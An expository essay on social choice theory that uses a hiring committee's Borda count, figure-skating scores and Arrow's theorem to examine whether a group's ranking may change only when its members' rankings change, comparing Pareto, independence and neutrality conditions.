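# Can a Group's Preferences Change Only When Its Members' Preferences Change? Pareto-Style Constraints in Social Choice Theory

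## Rankings, aggregation rules and Pareto conditions

Social choice theory studies how a group can reach a decision, or a ranking of its options, from the views of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded the subject in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. Some of its best-known conditions, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, require that when all the members think one option better than another, the group ranks it higher too. A related idea, which many people find just as obvious, is that if no member has changed their mind about two options, the group should not reverse its ranking of them. These two ideas are distinct, as a small example shows.

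Suppose the three members of a hiring committee, Ruth, Sam and Tove, each rank four applicants, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The committee uses the Borda count, which gives an applicant three points for every first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last, and orders the applicants by their totals. B has the highest total. Then a new reference for D arrives. Ruth reads it as high praise and moves D from last place to second, while Sam reads it as a polite warning and moves D from second place to last. Tove doesn't change her ranking. When the committee recounts the points, A has the highest total.

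| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, B, C, D | A, D, B, C |
| Sam | B, D, C, A | B, C, A, D |
| Tove | C, A, B, D | C, A, B, D |
| Points | B 6, A 5, C 5, D 2 | A 6, B 5, C 5, D 2 |

Ruth and Tove preferred A to B at both meetings, and Sam preferred B to A at both. D finished last both times, with two points. B's supporters will feel that B lost the job because of opinions about an applicant who was never a contender. A defender of the count can reply that the rankings did change, since Sam put two applicants between B and A at the first meeting and only one at the second, and that it is not obvious that a committee should ignore this.

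Two members changed their rankings in this example, but one is enough. In a case with fifteen voters from the same encyclopedia entry, a single voter changes their ranking but keeps *x* and *z* in the same order, and a Borda lead of 52 to 51 for *z* becomes a lead of 52 to 51 for *x*. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, constructs a panel in which one judge re-ranks some skaters but keeps A and B in the same order, and B takes first place from A. This happens under the Borda count, the rule that the International Skating Union used until 1998, and the rule that replaced it.

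### Rankings, profiles and rules

The options can be anything the group has to choose among (applicants, policies, distributions of income), provided that they exclude one another. The standard notation for rankings is the one Kenneth Arrow used in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that set out his approach. In this notation, *x* R *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*. A ranking is a relation R that is complete (for any *x* and *y*, either *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*, or both) and transitive (if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*). Strict preference, *x* P *y*, means that *x* R *y* holds and *y* R *x* does not. Indifference, *x* I *y*, means that *x* R *y* and *y* R *x* both hold.

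Ties are therefore allowed. The committee's own ranking at the first meeting contains one: B, then A and C level, then D. Completeness rules out pairs of options that aren't compared at all. A ranking also doesn't record how strong a preference is. Ruth's list shows that she prefers A to B, but not whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. Arrow left strength out on purpose because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

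A profile is a list of rankings of the same options, one for each member, written (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) for a group of *n*. Each of the two meetings in the table above has one profile. An aggregation rule F, which Arrow called a "social welfare function", assigns a group ranking R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ) to every profile. We can picture the rule as a table with a row for every possible profile and a group ranking at the end of each row. Three options can be ranked in thirteen ways, counting ties, so the table for a three-member group has 13³ = 2,197 rows. Two procedures that always give the same results count as the same rule.

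A choice rule has the same rows but ends each one with a single winning option. The Borda count becomes a choice rule once the committee adds a way to break ties for first place, and it then selects B at the first meeting and A at the second. Most groups need only a winner. Truchon remarks that, outside professional sport, people rarely want the whole collective ranking.

### What the Pareto conditions require

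There are three Pareto conditions in common use. Each applies to every profile and every pair of options *x* and *y*.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If every member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | If *x* Pᵢ *y* for all *i*, then *x* P *y* |
| Strong Pareto | If no member thinks *x* worse than *y* and at least one thinks it better, the group strictly prefers *x* | If *x* Rᵢ *y* for all *i* and *x* Pⱼ *y* for some *j*, then *x* P *y* |
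| Pareto indifference | If every member is indifferent between *x* and *y*, so is the group | If *x* Iᵢ *y* for all *i*, then *x* I *y* |

Any rule that satisfies strong Pareto also satisfies weak Pareto. The conditions do not otherwise imply one another, as two crude rules illustrate. If the committee copies Ruth's ranking, weak Pareto and Pareto indifference both hold, but strong Pareto fails because the committee declares a tie when Ruth is indifferent and the other two prefer *x*. If instead Sam settles any tie that Ruth leaves, Tove settles any that Sam leaves, and alphabetical order settles the rest, strong Pareto holds. Pareto indifference fails, however, because alphabetical order ranks one applicant above another even when all three members consider them equal. An older proposition of the economist Abram Bergson, which Arrow cites, overlaps with both strong Pareto and Pareto indifference.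 It requires the group to adopt one person's preference or indifference between two options when everyone else is indifferent between them.

Weak Pareto is a mild condition, but the familiar procedure of ranking applicants by their number of first places can violate it. If all three committee members put A first, B and D tie at zero, even if everyone prefers B to D. The Borda count satisfies weak Pareto because an applicant whom everyone prefers to another gets more points from every ballot.

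So the committee satisfied weak Pareto at both meetings, yet it reversed its ranking of A and B. This is possible because weak Pareto applies to each row of the table separately. To check it, one finds the pairs in a row on which all the members agree and sees whether the group ranking agrees with them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, borrow two terms from Peter Fishburn to describe this. Weak Pareto is an "intraprofile" condition, while a condition that links the results at different profiles is "interprofile". Pairwise independence, which requires the group's order of two options to depend only on the members' orders of those two, is interprofile. Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference are intraprofile, like weak Pareto.

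A rule can respond oddly to changes in members' rankings and still never contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the committee copies Ruth's ranking whenever Tove puts C first, and Sam's ranking otherwise. The group ranking is always some member's ranking, so it can't contradict a preference that all members share. At the first meeting Tove has C first, so the committee copies Ruth and A is on top. If Tove then raises A above C and changes nothing else, the committee switches to Sam's ranking, and A falls from first place to last because Tove ranked it higher.

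The Pareto conditions do limit change indirectly. If everyone strictly prefers B to D in two profiles, weak Pareto puts B above D in both, so the group cannot reverse that pair. Under strong Pareto and Pareto indifference together, the group can reverse its ranking of *x* and *y* without any member changing their mind about the pair only if at least one member strictly prefers *x* and at least one strictly prefers *y*. At the first meeting, the three members agreed only on B over D, so the other five of the six pairs were open to such a reversal.

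### Why not vote on each pair?

The committee could have avoided its reversal by using majority vote to compare the applicants two at a time. Ruth and Tove would outvote Sam on A against B at both meetings, however anyone ranks D.

The results of the committee's votes on pairs of options do not combine into a consistent ranking. Without D, the three rankings at either meeting are ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C by two to one, with Ruth and Sam in favour. If the committee's preferences are transitive, A should then beat C. But Sam and Tove both prefer C to A, so C wins that vote by two to one. Whichever of the three the committee picks, most of its members would prefer another. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785.

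Each member's ranking is consistent, and the cycle arises only when the votes are counted. Pairwise majority voting therefore gives no group ranking for some rows of the table, so it is not an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice uses a looser definition, which does not require the result to be a ranking.) Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

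With three members, three options and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle. If all profiles are equally likely, this share grows with the number of members and the number of options, though even slight departures from that assumption can reduce it considerably. For nine voters and three options, Truchon reports theoretical estimates from 0.056 to 0.17, which come from models that make cycles about as likely as they can be. Judges who have watched the same performance should agree far more than these models assume, yet Truchon found 19 majority cycles in data from 30 Olympic skating competitions, including one cycle that involved nine skaters. Most of the cycles were in the middle of the field, away from the medals. The skating figures are not directly comparable with the theoretical estimates, because a field of twenty skaters contains 1,140 trios and so offers many more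 chances for a cycle than a three-way vote.

### Two meanings of "change"

"The group changed its ranking although no member did" can describe either a comparison between profiles that the members might have had or a change in a group over time.

Arrow's framework compares possible profiles and does not track changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes two profiles as the preferences of the same people over the same options in two possible worlds. Arrow wanted a rule to cover many profiles because he imagined people choosing it before they know what anyone's preferences will be. An interprofile condition constrains how someone may fill in the rows of the table, so a rule can violate it even if the group meets only once.

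Rankings can change over time in more complicated ways. At the 1995 world figure skating championships, Nicole Bobek was second and Surya Bonaly third with only Michelle Kwan still to skate. Kwan finished fourth, but after her performance Bonaly was second and Bobek third. Flying Colours Maths' *Ice, Ice, Maybe* works out the points, of which the lowest total wins. Bobek had 0.5 from the short program and 3 for third place in the free skate, for a total of 3.5, while Bonaly had 2 from each, for a total of 4. Kwan then took third place in the free skate, which moved Bobek down to fourth there and raised her total to 4.5. Derek Bruff (2002) instead attributes the swap to judges' second places passing from Bobek to Kwan. If the standings that Flying Colours Maths took from a fan wiki are right, its explanation is better, because Bonaly was ahead of Bobek in the free skate both before and after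 Kwan's performance, so the reversal must have come from adding up the two programs.

Comparing rows of a table doesn't cover that case as it stands, because the list of skaters grew. An aggregation rule has a fixed set of members and options, so its table has no row that includes a new member or option. The hiring committee's members, applicants and method, however, stayed the same between meetings. The two meetings therefore correspond to two rows of one table, and any condition that links those rows also limits what the committee may do over time. If an applicant withdraws, a fourth member joins, or the committee drops the Borda count, the meetings no longer correspond to rows of the same table, and the condition no longer links them.

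Arrow moved between the two meanings. In his 1950 article, he describes an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their lists, and gives a points example with three voters and four candidates. With all four candidates, *x* beats *z* by ten points to eight. If *y*, whom every voter ranks below *x*, is removed, *x* and *z* tie at seven. Arrow uses this to support a condition about changes in voters' values, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theorem points out, the voters' values stay the same and only the set of available candidates changes.

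Some of Arrow's early critics did think in terms of actual change. In 1952 the economist Ian Little objected that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson went further and held that welfare economics needs only one profile, the one people actually have. Fleurbaey and Mongin, following Amartya Sen, argue that the number of profiles was irrelevant. Samuelson allowed the one profile to be any profile, which amounts to a full table, but he rejected any link between its rows.

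Social choice theorists have mostly continued to study those links and have focused less on what groups do over time. Work on deliberative polls is an exception. Christian List and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after group discussion to find out whether discussion brings them into a pattern that rules out majority cycles. The results were consistent with that idea, but it needs further testing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice.

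## Four ways to say that the group changes only with its members

At least four conditions fit the idea that a group should change its ranking only if a member changes theirs. They differ in how much of the members' rankings must stay the same, and in whether they compare possible profiles or actual dates. In the table, R₁, …, Rₙ are the members' rankings and R is the group's ranking in one situation, while R′₁, …, R′ₙ and R′ are the corresponding rankings in another. S is the set of options available at both dates.

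| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Profile dependence | If every member's whole ranking is the same in two situations, so is the group's | If Rᵢ = R′ᵢ for all *i*, then R = R′ |
| Pairwise independence | If every member ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, so does the group | If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on {*x*, *y*} for all *i*, then R and R′ agree on {*x*, *y*} |
| Positive association | If *x* rises or stays put in every member's ranking and nothing else moves, *x* does not fall in the group's ranking | If each R′ᵢ differs from Rᵢ at most in placing *x* higher, then *x* P *y* implies *x* P′ *y*, and *x* R *y* implies *x* R′ *y* |
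| Constancy over time | If no member's ranking of the remaining options changes between two dates, the group's ranking of them does not change either | If every member's ranking of S stays the same from date *t* to date *u*, then the group's rankings at *t* and *u* agree on S |

All four conditions have the form of a Pareto condition, which requires that something true of every member also be true of the group. In weak Pareto, it is a preference for *x* over *y*. In these four conditions, it is that their view has stayed the same or, in positive association, that they have not moved *x* down, so the members need not agree with one another. At both of the hiring committee's meetings, Ruth and Tove put A above B and Sam put B above A, so pairwise independence applied to that pair but weak Pareto did not.

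Pairwise independence implies profile dependence, because two identical rankings agree on every pair. Positive association also implies profile dependence, which is the case where nobody moves anything. Pairwise independence and positive association do not imply each other. The Borda count satisfies positive association, since raising *x* can only add to its points and take points from the others, but it violates pairwise independence. If the committee always adopts the reverse of Ruth's ranking, pairwise independence holds, because only her ranking of *x* and *y* affects how the group ranks them. Positive association fails, because *x* falls in the group's ranking whenever Ruth raises it.

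### What pairwise independence covers

Pairwise independence is a demanding condition. Without ties, three members can rank four applicants in 24³ = 13,824 ways, and an aggregation rule must assign a group ranking to each. Under pairwise independence, the group's ranking of A and B can depend only on which members prefer A, so there are eight cases to settle for each pair. With six pairs of applicants, settling 48 cases determines the whole rule. Arrow concluded that every method satisfying the condition is a form of voting in a generalised sense.

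Pairwise independence still allows a society's ranking to depend on things other than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a society of two people, Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul wants a transfer from Peter to himself, and Peter does not. Pairwise independence requires the society's ranking of the transfer and the status quo to stay the same unless Peter or Paul changes his mind about those two options. In a different pair of options, Paul is the rich one and the transfer takes money from a poor Peter. Each man still prefers to have more, so the pattern of preferences is the same. The society may approve the first transfer and reject the second, because pairwise independence does not constrain how it ranks one pair of options relative to how it ranks another. A stronger condition, strong neutrality, would require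 it to treat the two transfers alike.

Some statements of pairwise independence are worded too strongly. Under them, if *x* Rᵢ *y* holds in both profiles or in neither for each member, the same must be true of the group. The encyclopedia gives the example of a proposed reform. Suppose everyone is indifferent between the reform and the status quo in one profile and strictly prefers the reform in another. Every member thinks the reform at least as good in both profiles, so the faulty version prevents the group from keeping the status quo in the first and adopting the reform in the second. Pairwise independence allows this, because the members' preferences between the two did change.

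Arrow's own version concerned choices from a given set of options. If the members rank the options in that set the same way in two profiles, the group must make the same choice from it. "A given set" could mean one particular set or any set. As the encyclopedia entry explains, his theorem needs the condition to hold for any set, which is equivalent to pairwise independence because every pair of options is a set. If the condition applied only to the set of all options, it would require no more than profile dependence does.

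### A committee with a history

No aggregation rule can violate profile dependence, because it assigns only one group ranking to each profile. Arrow connected this assumption with utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham, who sought to ground the good of society in the good of individuals. Arrow's definition does not require any member's view to affect the group ranking, so a rule that ranks the options alphabetically at every profile also qualifies.

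Some groups do not use an aggregation rule. Suppose Ruth and Sam have a weekly meeting and change the day only if both consent. Ruth ranks the days Monday, Friday, Wednesday, and Sam ranks them Friday, Monday, Wednesday. If they currently meet on Monday, Ruth refuses to move to Friday, and if they currently meet on Friday, Sam refuses to move to Monday. The outcome therefore depends on the current day, even though each person's ranking is the same in both cases.

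This procedure never leaves them on a day when both would prefer another. If they start on Wednesday, they will agree to switch. Their rankings don't determine whether they switch to Monday or Friday, which may depend on who makes the first suggestion. A similar question comes up in the comments on *Why Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that models an agent as a committee whose members must all consent to any change. The agent keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it has, and one commenter asks which it would choose if it had neither. Another answers that the preferences don't determine this and that the choice depends on the system's internal structure.

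The effect comes from requiring unanimous consent, as a commenter on the post also observes, and not from disagreement alone. If Ruth alone chose the day, it would be Monday wherever they started. Markets can behave like the committee, because nobody has to trade against their will. In an example from the same discussion, a buyer offers a market 5,000 dollars for five shares. Many combinations of owners could supply them, and who sells affects who holds the money afterwards. The market may then respond differently to later offers, even if no trader's preferences have changed.

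If we describe the committee as preferring whichever of Monday and Friday it has, then its preference depends on its history, and profile dependence fails. A follow-up post, *Why Not Subagents?*, instead describes the preferences of such a market as incomplete. On that description, Ruth and Sam's committee has no preference between Monday and Friday. The committee's preferences then depend only on those of its members, but no longer form a ranking, because a ranking has to compare every pair.

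Treating disputed options as tied would not produce a ranking either. If Ruth's order is A, B, C and Sam's is C, A, B, both prefer A to B, but they disagree about how C compares with each. The group would then place A above B and tie C with both, which is not transitive. The committee also does not behave as if it were indifferent. In the LessWrong discussion, someone offers the agent a penny to exchange one topping for the other and a second penny to exchange them back. The agent refuses, although accepting both trades would have left it with its original topping and two pennies.

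According to a later comment, the post's author changed his mind about this kind of agent. Members who can make binding commitments could accept trades that one of them dislikes at the time, as long as they share the gains fairly over a longer period. For example, Ruth and Sam could agree to alternate between Monday and Friday, and it would then hardly matter where they started. They could also restore profile dependence by naming a permanent default, such as Monday, which applies unless both prefer another day, and a rule for choosing if both prefer several.

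### Staying the same over time

Under their original procedure, Ruth and Sam satisfy constancy over time once they have settled on Monday or Friday. Neither will agree to a day they consider worse, so the day stays the same as long as their rankings do. But a temporary change in one ranking can have a lasting effect. Suppose they meet on Monday, and for one term Ruth prefers Friday because of a class. They move to Friday. When the class ends, Ruth would like to return to Monday, but Sam refuses. The group now meets on a different day, although both members have the same rankings as at the start. Constancy over time allows this because Ruth's ranking changed along the way, but profile dependence does not allow it.

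A group can also satisfy profile dependence at each meeting but violate constancy over time. If the hiring committee drops the Borda count after its first meeting and copies Ruth's ranking instead, A replaces B at the top though no member has changed their mind. Both procedures are aggregation rules, but constancy over time also applies to changes of procedure. The committee's actual reversal does not violate constancy over time, because Ruth and Sam changed their rankings of D between the meetings and D was still an applicant.

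Suppose D withdraws and each member still ranks the other three applicants in the same order. The committee could keep its original Borda ranking and cross out D, which would leave the other three in the same order. Arrow pictured choice in general this way. The chooser ranks all conceivable options before knowing which will be available, then takes the highest available one. If the committee instead recounts the points without D, the order of the three can change.

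Pairwise independence alone would not prevent this, because it compares profiles over one list of options. A committee might copy Ruth's ranking when there are four applicants and Sam's when there are three. It would satisfy pairwise independence with either list, but it would reverse A and B when D withdrew. Despite his example of the candidate who dies, Arrow remarks in his article that positive association and independence concern changes in individual values over a fixed set of options. Consistency as the set of options varies comes instead from his requirement that the group have an ordering.

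### Pareto without stability, and stability without Pareto

Neither weak Pareto nor pairwise independence implies the other. If the committee always ranks applicants alphabetically, it satisfies pairwise independence, because its ranking never changes, but it violates weak Pareto when every member prefers B to A. The Borda count satisfies weak Pareto but violates pairwise independence. Copying Ruth's ranking satisfies both conditions, and ranking applicants by how many members rank them first violates both.

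Arrow associated constant rankings with the Platonic idea of an objective social good that does not depend on what anyone wants. The objection to a constant ranking is that it ignores the members' preferences. A condition that only requires the group's ranking to stay the same cannot express this objection, because a constant ranking never changes.

Weak Pareto keeps the group's preference fixed only while the members are unanimous. If no member is indifferent, a group of *n* members can divide over a pair of options in 2ⁿ ways, and weak Pareto determines the group's preference in only two of them. That is two out of eight for a committee of three, and two out of 1,024 for a committee of ten. Pairwise independence applies to every case. It requires the group's preference over the pair to be the same whenever each member's preference over the pair is the same, but it doesn't determine which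 option the group prefers.

The two conditions differ even more clearly in a case Arrow considers, a world with a single commodity, of which everyone wants as much as possible for themselves. Each person can then have only one ranking of the possible distributions, so there is only one profile. Arrow notes that his conditions about changes in members' rankings become irrelevant there. Weak Pareto still requires the group to prefer a distribution that gives everyone more.

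### How Arrow derived weak Pareto

Pairwise independence does not imply weak Pareto by itself, but it does together with positive association and non-imposition. In Arrow's terms, a rule is imposed if there are two distinct options *x* and *y* such that *x* R *y* holds at every profile. Non-imposition therefore means that, for any two distinct options, the group ranks each strictly above the other at some profile. The members need not share the group's preference at that profile.

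Weak Pareto is the first consequence Arrow drew from his conditions in 1950. For simplicity, he worked with two members and three options, though the argument works for any number of either. The goal is to show that if both members strictly prefer *x* to *y*, so does the group. The rankings in the first row below are only an example, because non-imposition doesn't determine the starting profile.

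| Step | Ruth | Sam | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z*, *x*, *y* | *y*, *x*, *z* | *x* above *y* | Non-imposition: some profile gives this result |
| 2 | *x*, *z*, *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x* above *y* | Positive association: only *x* has moved, and it has moved up |
| 3 | Any ranking with *x* above *y* | Any ranking with *x* above *y* | *x* above *y* | Pairwise independence: both members rank the pair as in step 2 |

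We start with any profile at which the group prefers *x* to *y*. We then move *x* to the top of each member's ranking and leave the other options in their existing order. By positive association, the group still prefers *x* to *y*, and now both members do too. By pairwise independence, the group therefore prefers *x* to *y* at every profile where both members do, wherever they rank *z*. Since *x* and *y* could be any two options, weak Pareto holds.

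The argument assumes that the rule covers the profile in step 2, which may not be true if the rule handles only some of the possible rankings. The argument also needs all three conditions, since each of the following rules fails only one of them and can violate weak Pareto. Alphabetical order fails non-imposition, reversing Ruth's ranking fails positive association, and ranking applicants by their number of first places fails pairwise independence.

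None of the three conditions refers to agreement among the members. Yet anyone who accepts them as conditions on how a group's ranking may respond to its members must also accept weak Pareto, at least for rules that cover every profile. Weak Pareto does not imply all three, since the Borda count satisfies it but violates pairwise independence. It does imply non-imposition, because either of two options is ranked above the other when everyone prefers it.

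The argument does not establish strong Pareto, since a rule that copies Ruth's ranking satisfies all three conditions but violates strong Pareto. Arrow says in a footnote that a slightly stronger form of positive association would be enough to prove Bergson's proposition about cases in which everyone but one person is indifferent.

Arrow restated his conditions in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, assuming weak Pareto directly instead of deriving it from positive association and non-imposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theorem in this form. The newer assumptions are weaker, so they cover more rules. For example, if the committee copies Ruth's ranking and settles her ties by reversing Sam's, its rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence but violates positive association. In the 1963 version, pairwise independence is the only condition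 that links the results at different profiles.

### Five procedures compared

The table below compares five procedures. The entries for majority voting describe the results of pairwise votes, whether or not those results form a ranking. The last row covers comparisons between the group's current option and one other. Its entries for profile dependence, pairwise independence and positive association are "No" because the same preferences can lead to different results from different starting points. All three would be "Yes" if the starting point were fixed, but the procedure would still not give a full ranking, because it would not compare the other options with one another. Only copying one member's ranking satisfies everything listed, and it makes that member a dictator in Arrow's sense, someone whose every strict preference is also the group's, whatever the others prefer.

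| Procedure | Always gives a ranking | Profile dependence | Pairwise independence | Positive association | Constancy over time | Weak Pareto | Non-imposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not if the group recounts after a withdrawal | Yes | Yes |
| Copying one member's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
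| Constant ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimous consent to leave the status quo | No | No | No | No | Yes, once the group has settled | Yes | Yes |

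## Whether it is a requirement of rationality

Arrow called his conditions value judgments and wrote that together they express "citizens' sovereignty and rationality". He used "citizens' sovereignty" for positive association and non-imposition together, meaning that the members' values determine the group's preferences and move them in the expected direction. Rationality meant that the group has a complete and transitive ranking. Pairwise independence does not follow from either idea, so it needs a separate defence.

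### Arguments for the constraint

Arrow thought that a group ranking that never changes presupposes a Platonic social good, an idea that people had used to justify government by an elite. He instead followed the utilitarians, who held that the social good is made up of individuals' desires. If it consists only of those desires, it cannot change while they all stay the same.

That argument supports profile dependence but not pairwise independence, because the members' desires include their views about D. When the hiring committee reversed its ranking of A and B after Ruth and Sam re-ranked D, it was responding only to what its members wanted.

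Arrow defended pairwise independence itself with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He thought the group should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose by the rankings that remain, since otherwise the winner would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one, because only the options change in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a contrary view from Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman.

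The hiring committee can follow Arrow's advice about dead candidates and still violate pairwise independence. If D withdraws after either meeting, crossing out D leaves the same three lists, ABC, BCA and CAB, and a recount gives each remaining applicant three points. The result depends only on how the members rank the remaining applicants, as Arrow wanted. But if D stays, B comes first at one meeting and A at the other. Arrow's example supports pairwise independence only if we also assume that the group must rank A and B, when all four applicants are present, as it would choose between them if C and D had withdrawn. Someone who thinks that a group should have one ranking for every set of options will accept this assumption, but others need not.

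Even the advice to cross out a dead candidate's name is open to question. Pearce (2021) argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* that if the winner dies, the voters' rankings of the winner against the other candidates may still help show who would be the best replacement. If a losing candidate dies, Pearce would keep the winner. On this view, the date of the death can reasonably matter, because voters never rank a candidate who dies before the poll, so the group knows less about the voters' preferences.

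In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow added the argument that judgments about welfare should rest on observable behaviour, and that we cannot observe preferences about options society can't have. Hansson replied that this concerns only the options available on a given occasion, whereas Arrow's theorem needs the condition to hold for every set of options, including every pair. Gerry Mackie illustrates the difference with the American presidential election of 2000. Nobody needs to know how voters would have ranked Abraham Lincoln to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush. But pairwise independence also excludes voters' preferences about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, even though these were as observable as any others. The same is true of preferences about D, whom all three committee members ranked at both meetings.

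Arrow also worried that using the rest of each ranking would mean comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which he thought meaningless. Clifford Hildreth answered in 1953 that any rule without a dictator already settles conflicts between people on the basis of their rankings. If that counts as a forbidden comparison, no acceptable rule exists, and Arrow's theorem isn't needed to show this.

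A more practical argument is that pairwise independence protects a vote against dishonest ballots, though Arrow's own presentation did not rely on this. Suppose that in a Borda count two voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D, so that B beats A by eight points to seven. If the third voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to six points and A wins. Iain McLean concludes that without the condition "you have gross manipulability", and later theorems connect independence and resistance to manipulation more systematically. This is a good reason for caution with the Borda count where voters may lie. It has less force where the group knows its members' true rankings, as Arrow assumed, and it gives no reason to call the hiring committee irrational, since Ruth and Sam sincerely changed their minds about D.

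### Why should a group have a ranking at all?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied consistency, a property of individual choice, to groups. Cyclic preferences may be a sign of confusion in one person, but clear-headed people who disagree can produce cyclic majorities, so it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong when a group has them.

Arrow replied in 1963 that a transitive group ranking makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott developed the idea in 1973. He imagined a group that divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the group starts with the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins. Whoever sets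 the agenda may therefore decide the outcome. This matters in legislatures, and Arrow had already cited Congress's votes on federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Path independence is only a partial answer to Buchanan, because it does not require a full ranking. Plott found that transitive strict preference is enough for path independence, even if indifference is not transitive. Amartya Sen had shown that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard proved that it allows only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group prefers *x* to *y* whenever all the members of some inner circle do, and any one of them can block a group preference that goes against their own. If the circle includes everyone, one such rule declares a tie between any two options that the members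 disagree about, which does little to help a group settle disagreements.

Path independence also has little to do with whether a group may change its ranking. A committee that computes a Borda ranking of all four applicants and uses it for every choice among them will reach the same result however it divides them up, but it can still reverse A and B at its next meeting. Majority voting on pairs satisfies pairwise independence but fails path independence. Someone persuaded by Buchanan could keep pairwise independence and give up the ranking, while someone persuaded by Arrow's reply could do the opposite.

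### Little, Bergson and Samuelson

Ian Little objected to the constraint itself, arguing that when tastes change, the new ranking need not resemble the old one. If he is right, weak Pareto still makes sense, but pairwise independence and positive association do not, because they use the ranking under one set of preferences to restrict the ranking under another.

Little's view suits an economist who wants to judge how well one society is doing. That was the purpose of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson's "social welfare function", which differs from Arrow's rule of the same name. It assigns a number to every possible distribution of goods and work, with higher numbers for distributions that are better according to some ethical view. Samuelson allowed the view to be anyone's, including that of a benevolent despot, a misanthrope or God. Because this function needs only people's actual preference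 profile, Samuelson suggested in 1967 that Arrow's rule was better described as a constitution.

Sen pointed out in 1977 that Samuelson's real objection was to any link between the results at different profiles. Arrow reached a similar diagnosis in 1983, writing that the discussion gets its force from the assumption that there should be some consistency between the rankings of different societies. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that Samuelson never fully saw this.

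There are at least two reasons to ask what a rule does at other profiles, but neither shows that the results must agree in the way that pairwise independence requires. Serge Kolm suggested that when we try to justify a procedure, it matters what preferences people might have had. Another reason is that the recorded preferences may be wrong. If a clerk may have miscopied Ruth's opinion of D, the committee would like to know whether the choice between A and B depends on that opinion.

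A group that chooses a voting rule in advance has more reason than Samuelson's economist to care about these links. One of the rules described earlier copies Ruth's ranking when Tove puts C first and copies Sam's otherwise, so A can fall from first place to last because Tove ranked it higher. On Little's position, we cannot criticise this rule, because each of its results, taken alone, is a member's sincere ranking. But positive association rules it out, and the Borda count satisfies positive association, so we can reject Little's objection without accepting pairwise independence.

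### Impossibility with a single profile

Arrow's theorem is about many profiles, so it seemed not to concern Samuelson if he needed only one. In 1976 Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng tried to answer this objection by proving versions of the theorem for a single profile. Pairwise independence constrains nothing in that setting because there is no other profile to compare, so they replaced it with a neutrality condition, which compares different pairs of options within the single profile.

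| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Pairwise independence | If every member ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, so does the group |
| Single-profile neutrality | If, within one profile, every member ranks *x* against *y* the way they rank *z* against *w*, so does the group |
| Strong neutrality | If every member ranks *x* against *y* in one profile the way they rank *z* against *w* in the same or another profile, so does the group |

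By the theorem, weak Pareto and single-profile neutrality together make someone a dictator if the profile is varied enough. A profile is varied enough if, for every way the members could rank three options, it contains three options that they do rank that way. The hiring committee's profiles are far too small for this, since its three members could rank three options in 2,197 ways and four applicants supply only 24 ordered trios. But a society choosing among distributions of goods has many more options, and Fleurbaey and Mongin note that the result carries over to the cases economists study.

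The proof is short for two people. The options can be placed on a map, where those further east are better for Ruth and those further north are better for Sam. By weak Pareto, the group ranks everything north-east of an option *x* in the middle above *x*, and everything south-west below it. Every option to the south-east is better than *x* for Ruth and worse for Sam, so by neutrality the group must rank them all the same way against *x*. They cannot all tie with *x*, because they would then tie with one another, even though some are better than others for both people. If they all rank above *x*, the group sides with Ruth in this conflict and, by neutrality, in every other conflict between her and Sam. If they all rank below *x*, the group always sides with Sam.

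Since dictatorship follows so quickly, Samuelson replied in 1977 that neutrality was a gratuitous assumption. His counterexample, which Pearce recounts, involved dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose each wants as many as possible and the first person has all 100. Most of us would consider it an improvement to give one to the second person. The second person favours this transfer and the first opposes it, and they would disagree in the same way about every later transfer, including the one that takes the first person's last chocolate and gives it to the second, who already has 99. Under neutrality, if the first transfer is an improvement then so are all the others, and the best outcome is for the second person to have all 100.

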